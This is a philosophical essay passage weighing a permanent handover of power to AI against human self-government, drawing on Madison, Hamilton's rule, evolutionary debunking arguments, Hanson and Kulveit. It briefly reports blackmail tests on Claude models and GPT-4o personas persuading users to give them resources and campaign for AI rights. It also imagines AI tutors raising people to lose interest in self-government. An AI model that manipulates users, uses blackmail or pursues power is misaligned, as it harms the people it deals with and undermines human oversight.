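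Supporters of a handover could appeal to Madison instead. He thought the living owe something for the benefits they inherit, and later generations would inherit peace, medicine and wealth from a handover. But Madison was defending debts, which a nation can eventually pay off. If a handover were irreversible, later generations would never regain self-government, however long they had gone without it.

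Supporters might also compare humanity to Ulysses, who gave up control because he knew he would misuse it. Humans may well destroy themselves in a war that wiser rulers would have avoided. Yet the adults of 2035 would have little reason to think themselves saner than their great-grandchildren. The AIs would also make their own decisions, while Ulysses's crew only followed his instructions. And Ulysses gave up control only temporarily, since the crew untied him after passing the island.

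Bentham's Bulldog wants to hand power to AIs that keep reflecting and changing their minds, so the handover need not produce value lock-in. But if it were permanent, only the AIs would have something like generational sovereignty. New models could revise what earlier ones had decided, and each new generation of humans would have to accept the results.

Carlsmith's reply is also a good answer to anyone who says that a handover made them worse off than they would otherwise have been. Like climate policy, a handover would affect who was born later, and it could hardly have overridden those people before they existed. But the reply doesn't answer the dead-hand objection, which concerns what happens to people once they are alive. Locking Bob up would override him even though creating him did not. Similarly, people born after a handover will have their own opinions about how they should live, and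 a decision made before their birth will prevent them from acting on those opinions together.

The AIs could avoid this conflict by raising people who never wanted to govern. With AI tutors from infancy, later generations might find self-government as unappealing as most people now find hereditary monarchy. Their lack of complaint would not be enough to justify the arrangement, since the dictator's loyal copies would not complain either. Much would depend on whether the tutors had let their pupils hear the case for self-government and take it seriously.

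Refusing a handover would also affect later people, who might miss cures that AI rule would have brought sooner. But as long as humanity survives the wait, they could still choose a handover themselves, so waiting respects their right to decide, though it doesn't help people who die in the meantime.

A handover could instead have an expiry date, like Jefferson's laws, and lapse after twenty years unless people voted to renew it. In principle, that would meet Paine's objection. But Madison feared that a government with an expiry date might leave the country with no government, and this danger would be greater after twenty years of AI rule. If no living judge had decided a case without AI and no engineer knew how to run the power grid, voters could hardly refuse to renew the handover. For voters to have a real choice, people would have to keep running some courts, hospitals and power stations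 themselves throughout the twenty years, even if AIs could run them better.

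## Whether evolution explains away parents' acceptance

Parents seem content to let their children outdo and outlast them, which is much of the appeal of comparing AI systems to children. But if natural selection gave parents this feeling because it helped spread their genes, the feeling may be poor evidence that anyone should accept being surpassed, whether by children or by AI. This argument assumes that parents do feel content, and psychologists have found that they do only up to a point.

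### How parents react to being outdone

For *My Children and Me* (1994), Ryff, Lee and colleagues interviewed 215 parents (average age about 54) about how their grown children had turned out. Parents who thought their children were happy and well adjusted tended to feel better about their own lives. But parents who saw their children as better adjusted than themselves had lower well-being. The researchers had expected the opposite, because the American dream is that one's children will do better.

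In *Success, Social Comparison, and Self-Assessment*, Schmutte and Ryff (1994) looked more closely at these parents, who came from one county in the American Midwest and had 542 grown children between them. Parents compared each child with themselves at the same age, on a scale from 1 (a lot worse) to 5 (a lot better). On average, they thought their children had done slightly better than they had, with ratings of about 3.5 for education and work and 3.2 for happiness and relationships.

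Mothers reacted most strongly to daughters. Among mothers whose daughters were equally well adjusted, those who thought the daughter was doing better than they once had were more depressed and accepted themselves less. The comparison accounted for 19% to 26% of the differences between mothers on these two measures. Fathers' well-being was unrelated to whether a child had outdone them in education or work, but it tended to be lower if a child, especially a daughter, had outdone them in relationships.

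These results don't prove that a child's success hurts. If two mothers have equally happy daughters and only one says her daughter is doing much better than she did, that mother must rate her own youth lower than the other mother rates hers. Depression could itself lead her to answer that way. Schmutte and Ryff point out that parents' reports about their children agreed well with their spouses' reports, but that agreement doesn't show that the parents remembered their own youth accurately.

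The sociologist Deborah Carr studied how 611 mothers from a survey of Wisconsin's high school class of 1957 compared their own success at work with their daughters'. According to the University of Michigan's *Daughters more successful but less happy* (2001), 64% said they had done worse than their daughters at the same age, 25% about as well and 11% better. UPI (2001) quotes Carr as saying that, contrary to theory, this comparison did not hurt the women's self-esteem.

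Carr then looked at longer interviews with 16 of the mothers. Many were proud of their daughters' careers, but few thought their daughters' lives were more desirable than their own. They mentioned their daughters' stress, strained marriages or lack of a husband. Carr suggests that dwelling on these problems may have protected the mothers' self-esteem. If so, they accepted being surpassed partly by denying that their daughters had surpassed them in the things they cared about most.

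A Mexican study gives better evidence about cause and effect, though on a slightly different question. In 1993 Mexico raised compulsory schooling from six years to nine. *Does schooling attained by adult children affect parents' psychosocial well-being* (Gutierrez, Courtin and colleagues, 2024) compared 7,186 older parents whose eldest children were born either just too early or just late enough for the law to apply. The parents had 6.7 years of schooling on average, and their eldest children had 11.2. Each extra year of schooling for the eldest child lowered parents' scores on a nine-item list of depressive symptoms by an estimated 0.25, though the uncertainty range just reached zero. Life satisfaction did not change.

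These parents may have been glad for their children, but they may also have gained something themselves. Most older Mexicans have no formal pension, and children with more education can send more money and help their parents find medical care. Parents can also see their own ambitions fulfilled through their children. In *My Child Redeems My Broken Dreams*, Brummelman, Thomaes and colleagues (2013) asked 73 parents to think about either their own unfulfilled ambitions or other people's. After thinking about their own, parents who saw their child as part of themselves wanted the child to fulfil those ambitions. A father who failed to become a doctor may be more delighted when his own son becomes one than when a neighbour's son does.

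Parents also care about how their children do in absolute terms. *Middle Aged Mothers and Fathers Only as Happy as Their Least Happy* (UT Austin, 2011) describes a study of 633 middle-aged adults with 1,251 grown children. Having several successful children raised parents' well-being, while even one child's problems lowered it. So parents generally want their children to do well, but may still find it uncomfortable if a child outdoes them. None of these studies tested whether parents would hand over a farm or a vote to their children.

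### Why natural selection would favour it

In 1964 the biologist W. D. Hamilton worked out when natural selection favours helping another animal at a cost to oneself. Hamilton's rule is

*rb* > *c*,

where *c* is the cost to the helper and *b* is the benefit to the recipient, both measured in surviving offspring. Relatedness, *r*, measures how much more alike the two are genetically than random members of the population. It is 0.5 for a parent and child.

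For example, a woman might have a plot of land on which she could raise one more child. If she gives it to her daughter, who can raise three more children there, then *rb* is 0.5 × 3 = 1.5, which is greater than the cost of 1, so selection favours the gift. If the daughter could raise only one more child, *rb* would be 0.5 and selection would favour keeping the land. Once the mother is too old to have children, the cost to her falls towards zero, so even a small benefit to her daughter is enough for selection to favour the gift.

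| Recipient | Relatedness | Benefit needed to outweigh a cost of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Child | 0.5 | More than 2 |
| Grandchild | 0.25 | More than 4 |
| First cousin | 0.125 | More than 8 |
| Stranger's child | 0 | No benefit is enough |
| AI system | 0 | No benefit is enough |

An AI system has no genes, so *rb* is zero however much the AI would gain. Selection could still favour building AIs that help one's family, because the builder or the builder's relatives would benefit. But it could not favour giving up one's descendants' place in the world for the AI's sake.

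Even with children, selection doesn't favour giving them everything they want. The biologist Robert Trivers explained why in 1974. A mother is equally related to all her children, but each child is twice as closely related to itself as to a full brother or sister. If another month of milk would benefit a baby by 3 units and harm the mother's next baby by 4, she does better to stop. For the first baby, its sibling's loss counts half as much, as 2, which is less than its own gain of 3. Selection therefore favours babies that demand the milk and mothers that refuse it. Families can have the same conflict over property, as when a son wants the whole farm at thirty and his father wants to divide it among three children.

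This theory predicts that parents will help their children a great deal but resist being taken over by them. The mixture of pride and discomfort in the surveys fits that prediction, but it would fit many others too.

Hamilton's rule doesn't explain why people accept other people's children as successors. A retired judge may be glad that a capable young stranger now has his job, although the stranger is no more related to him than an AI is. Perhaps parental feeling extends to young people in general, or perhaps he learned from his society that judges should make way. He may also expect good judges to keep him safe in his old age. Evolution therefore explains a father's feelings about his own son much better than it explains acceptance of generational succession as a whole.

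### The debunking argument

A debunking argument claims that a belief lacks support because what caused it had no connection with its truth. SIUE's *Debunking Arguments*, a teaching outline from Southern Illinois University Edwardsville, separates the causal premise of such arguments from the epistemic ones, which concern evidence. Applied to parents, the argument might run:

1. Parents accept being surpassed by their children because this attitude spread their ancestors' genes.
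2. It would have spread them whether or not being surpassed is good.
3. If a process unconnected with the truth produced a belief, the fact that people hold the belief is no evidence for it.
4. So parents' acceptance is no evidence that being surpassed is good.
5. So it gives no support to accepting AI succession.

A thermometer stuck at 20 degrees illustrates premise 3. The room may be at 20 degrees, but the reading gives no reason to think so. Similarly, the argument doesn't show that being surpassed is bad.

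The philosopher Sharon Street defended a much broader argument of this kind in "A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value" (2006). Moral realists think that some things are good or bad whatever anyone thinks or wants. One of Street's examples is the belief that we owe more to our own children than to strangers. Realists could say that selection had no connection with moral truth, but then it would be a remarkable coincidence if selection had led us to it. Or they could say that selection favoured ancestors who grasped the truth. Street thinks a better explanation is that ancestors who cared for their children left more descendants, which would have happened even if there were no moral truths about children.

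Kahane (2011), in *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments*, identifies one of two problems with using such arguments against particular moral beliefs as their dependence on moral truth being objective. If what is good for us depends on what we would care about after reflection, there is no separate truth that evolution could have led us away from. Street herself prefers a view of this sort. On that view, a father who has learned all about Hamilton's rule and still welcomes being outdone by his daughter could have a good reason for welcoming it.

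The other problem is that the argument is hard to limit to parents' acceptance. Selection presumably also gave people the beliefs that pain is bad and that their own survival matters. If selection's influence discredits parents' acceptance, it seems to discredit these beliefs too, along with the belief that human extinction would be terrible. The argument may even undermine its own premise 3, because the truth of an abstract principle about evidence doesn't cause anyone to believe it. An opponent of AI succession who wants to debunk only parents' acceptance has to show that its origin is worse than the origins of other values.

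A more modest argument avoids this difficulty. People like sweet things because sweetness was a good sign of ripe fruit, but antifreeze is also sweet. Sweetness is therefore a poor guide to whether an unfamiliar liquid is safe to drink, though this doesn't discredit our enjoyment of fruit. Likewise, parents may be right to welcome being surpassed by their children, but if selection shaped that feeling as a response to children, a similar feeling about an AI is weak evidence that we should welcome being surpassed by it.

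### Hanson's opposite use of evolution

Sinclair's *Belief Pills and the Possibility of Moral Epistemology* contrasts pessimists, who think evolution undermines morality, with optimists, who think it vindicates moral claims or practice. Hanson is closer to the optimists. He argued in *Quillette* that natural selection favours loving one's descendants, even very strange ones, and that treating them as rivals is a "huge evolutionary mistake". He thinks recent progress has made human-level AI feel real, triggering an instinctive fear of powerful outsiders that leads people to compare AIs to hostile aliens.

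Hanson can count AIs as descendants only because he uses "genes" in a wide sense that includes culture. *Are AIs really our descendants?* (2024), a blog post criticising his essay, objects that he treats separate kinds of inheritance as one. A human carries several lines of inheritance, including DNA, culture and gut bacteria, and each has its own descendants. Bacteria that leave the body would count as a person's descendants on Hanson's definition, but nobody feels obliged to favour them. The blogger thinks that people who object to being replaced by machines are defending one line of inheritance against competition from another, and that they are not mistaken to do so.

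The distinction matters because what helps spread genes can hinder the spread of culture, and vice versa. A celibate priest who teaches a thousand children may spread his beliefs widely, but he has no children to inherit his genes. The blogger also blames culture for falling birth rates, arguing that people who spend time and money learning and spreading ideas have less of both for raising babies. What selection favours therefore depends on which kind of inheritance is meant. The instincts that Hanson wants to correct presumably evolved largely because they helped to spread DNA, which AIs will not carry.

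Hanson could propose a cultural version of Hamilton's rule, in which *r* measures shared culture. But the original rule counts only resemblance above the average. Two strangers have almost identical DNA, yet their relatedness is zero because everyone else has nearly the same DNA too. By the same reasoning, an AI's valuing music and law would add little to its relatedness to us, just as it would add little to its connectedness on Hendrycks's measure. Hanson might reply that the comparison should include possible minds with no human culture at all. An AI that valued music would then count as related to us, but our children would still usually be more closely related, so the rule would favour them wherever the two competed.

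Even if selection did favour loving AIs, that alone would be no reason to love them. Male lions that take over a pride often kill their predecessors' cubs, which brings the mothers back into heat sooner. Selection favours this behaviour, but that gives human stepfathers no reason to kill their stepchildren.

Hanson's argument works better as a criticism of people who already trust their instincts. If someone fears AIs only because they feel like an enemy tribe, it is fair to ask whether a feeling that evolved among human tribes is a good guide to AIs. The feeling may also lead people to assume that all AIs are on one side. Tall people could probably defeat short people in a war, but they have never formed an army, because height gives them no common cause. AIs might likewise have conflicting aims.

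### Whether fear is as suspect as acceptance

If an evolutionary origin discredits parents' acceptance, it should also discredit an instinctive fear of outsiders, though less strongly. Fear is partly about danger, and selection favored fears that matched real dangers to some extent, because animals that ignored predators died. It is harder to see how ancestors could have died from being wrong about whether it is good to be surpassed.

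That connection makes fear useful but not necessarily accurate. An animal that runs from a rustle in the grass wastes a little energy if it was only the wind, but one that stays may die if it was a lion. If being caught is 100 times as bad as running, then running is worthwhile whenever the chance of a lion is above 1%. An animal with well-adapted fears could therefore be wrong nearly every time it ran. Similarly, people could feel strongly that AI is dangerous even if the probability of disaster were quite low, though even a low probability would matter when the loss is as large as extinction.

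People also have reasons to worry about AI that don't depend on instincts such as fear of strangers. The results of the blackmail tests on Claude models are one example. Hanson can offer independent reasons too, such as his forecast that AIs will take on human roles and values. Once both sides rely on evidence of this kind, the evolutionary history of their feelings matters much less.

### Cuckoos and borrowed parental feeling

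Parental feeling can benefit an unrelated creature. A common cuckoo lays her egg in the nest of a smaller bird, such as a reed warbler. Soon after hatching, the young cuckoo pushes the warblers' own eggs or chicks out of the nest. The warblers keep feeding it even when it is several times their size. They respond to its rapid begging call, which sounds like a whole brood of hungry warbler chicks. Under Hamilton's rule, selection should act against this care, because the cuckoo is unrelated to the warblers and they lose their entire brood. But selection has left them responding to signs that usually came from their own chicks, and the cuckoo produces those signs too.

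AI systems could come to exploit human feelings in a similar way, even if nobody intended it. In *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, Jan Kulveit, who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, describes how this might happen. Unmoderated AI personas that form emotional bonds with users, say they are conscious or make people feel protective will tend to get more attention and resources, and so will spread. Some personas of GPT-4o have already persuaded users to give them resources and campaign for AI rights. Companies that want their products to seem harmless create the opposite pressure, often by instructing models to deny being conscious. Neither pressure makes what a model says about itself more reliable.

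However, a lack of shared genes doesn't by itself show that parental feeling is mistaken. An adoptive mother may love an unrelated child, and few people think she is making a mistake. Unlike the warblers, which lose their own chicks to an intruder they can't recognise, she knows the child isn't biologically hers, and the child doesn't displace her other children. Someone who feels parental towards an AI could ask whether they would feel the same if they understood how it worked, and whether it would displace anyone else. A person who knew what an AI companion was and still cared for it might be more like the adoptive mother than the warblers.

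### Debunking successionism by its appeal

Kulveit also offers a debunking explanation of successionism itself, based on how ideas spread between people rather than on genes. Most people who build advanced AI know the arguments that it could be disastrous, yet they keep building it and want to think of themselves as good. They may also be sad at the thought of becoming obsolete, afraid of being on the wrong side of history, and used to thinking of technical progress as good. An idea that eases all these tensions is likely to spread whether or not it is true.

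Such an idea can arise without anyone designing it. People recombine ideas already in circulation, such as that humans are only apes, that preferring humans is like racism, or that progress is unstoppable, and the combinations that bring the most relief catch on. Kulveit includes the idea that AIs are our children among these, quoting Moravec and Sutton. It is well suited to bringing relief because it presents losing one's place as something parents do with pride.

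The essay sets aside whether successionist claims are true, although Kulveit says he considers them false and dangerous. A comforting belief can be correct, as when an accurate test result relieves a patient. One commenter objected that explanations of this kind could undermine almost any belief. The economist Tyler Cowen has suggested, for instance, that people are drawn to worries about AI risk partly because they enjoy having a secret and momentous insight. Another commenter complained that most people interested in how ideas spread want a scientific reason why their opponents are wrong, and don't make predictions that could fail.

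In what appears to be his reply, Kulveit says he doesn't think most ideas spread by relieving tension. He thinks successionism needs a special explanation because it doesn't help people predict or do anything, and because almost no philosophers endorse the forms he discusses. He also thinks questions about value are so hard that people can find impressive arguments for nearly any position, so he expects many to choose a position first and find the arguments later. This is a fair warning about slogans and social media posts. But Shiller, a philosopher, defends replacement with explicit premises, and the comfort readers take from his conclusion doesn't make any of those premises more or less plausible.

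Kulveit thinks the tension is greatest among people close to AI development, which implies that successionism should be more common among them than among equally well-informed outsiders. Researchers could test this with a survey, but even if the survey confirmed it, the reason might only be that people who already liked the idea had chosen to work on AI.

One reply to successionism that Kulveit lists is that most people want their children to inherit the future. An opponent could try to debunk that wish in the same way, since genetic evolution explains it at least as well as cultural evolution explains successionism. The wish would still matter for consent, because people can refuse to give something away regardless of why they are attached to it.

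### Fairness and love

People can also accept being surpassed for reasons that don't depend on parental instinct. One is that newcomers have a claim to a turn in power, as in the imaginary country where nobody ages. A childless judge can accept that claim and retire on time, even if he dislikes his successor. A debunker could reply that the sense of fairness evolved too, perhaps because people avoided partners who cheated them, but that reply would cast doubt on nearly every moral belief. The argument from fairness supports making room for AIs only if they have a similar claim to a turn.

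Love doesn't need the same kind of defence, because it isn't mainly a belief that could turn out to be false. A mother who learns that hormones helped to cause her love for her newborn daughter has not discovered that she was wrong to love her. If she wants her daughter to have a better life than her own, her reason is her daughter's good, and she can keep that reason while admitting that comparing their lives sometimes hurts. But love is for someone in particular. An engineer who has grown fond of a model may have a reason to want it to do well, but that fondness gives people who don't share it no reason to leave the world to the model.
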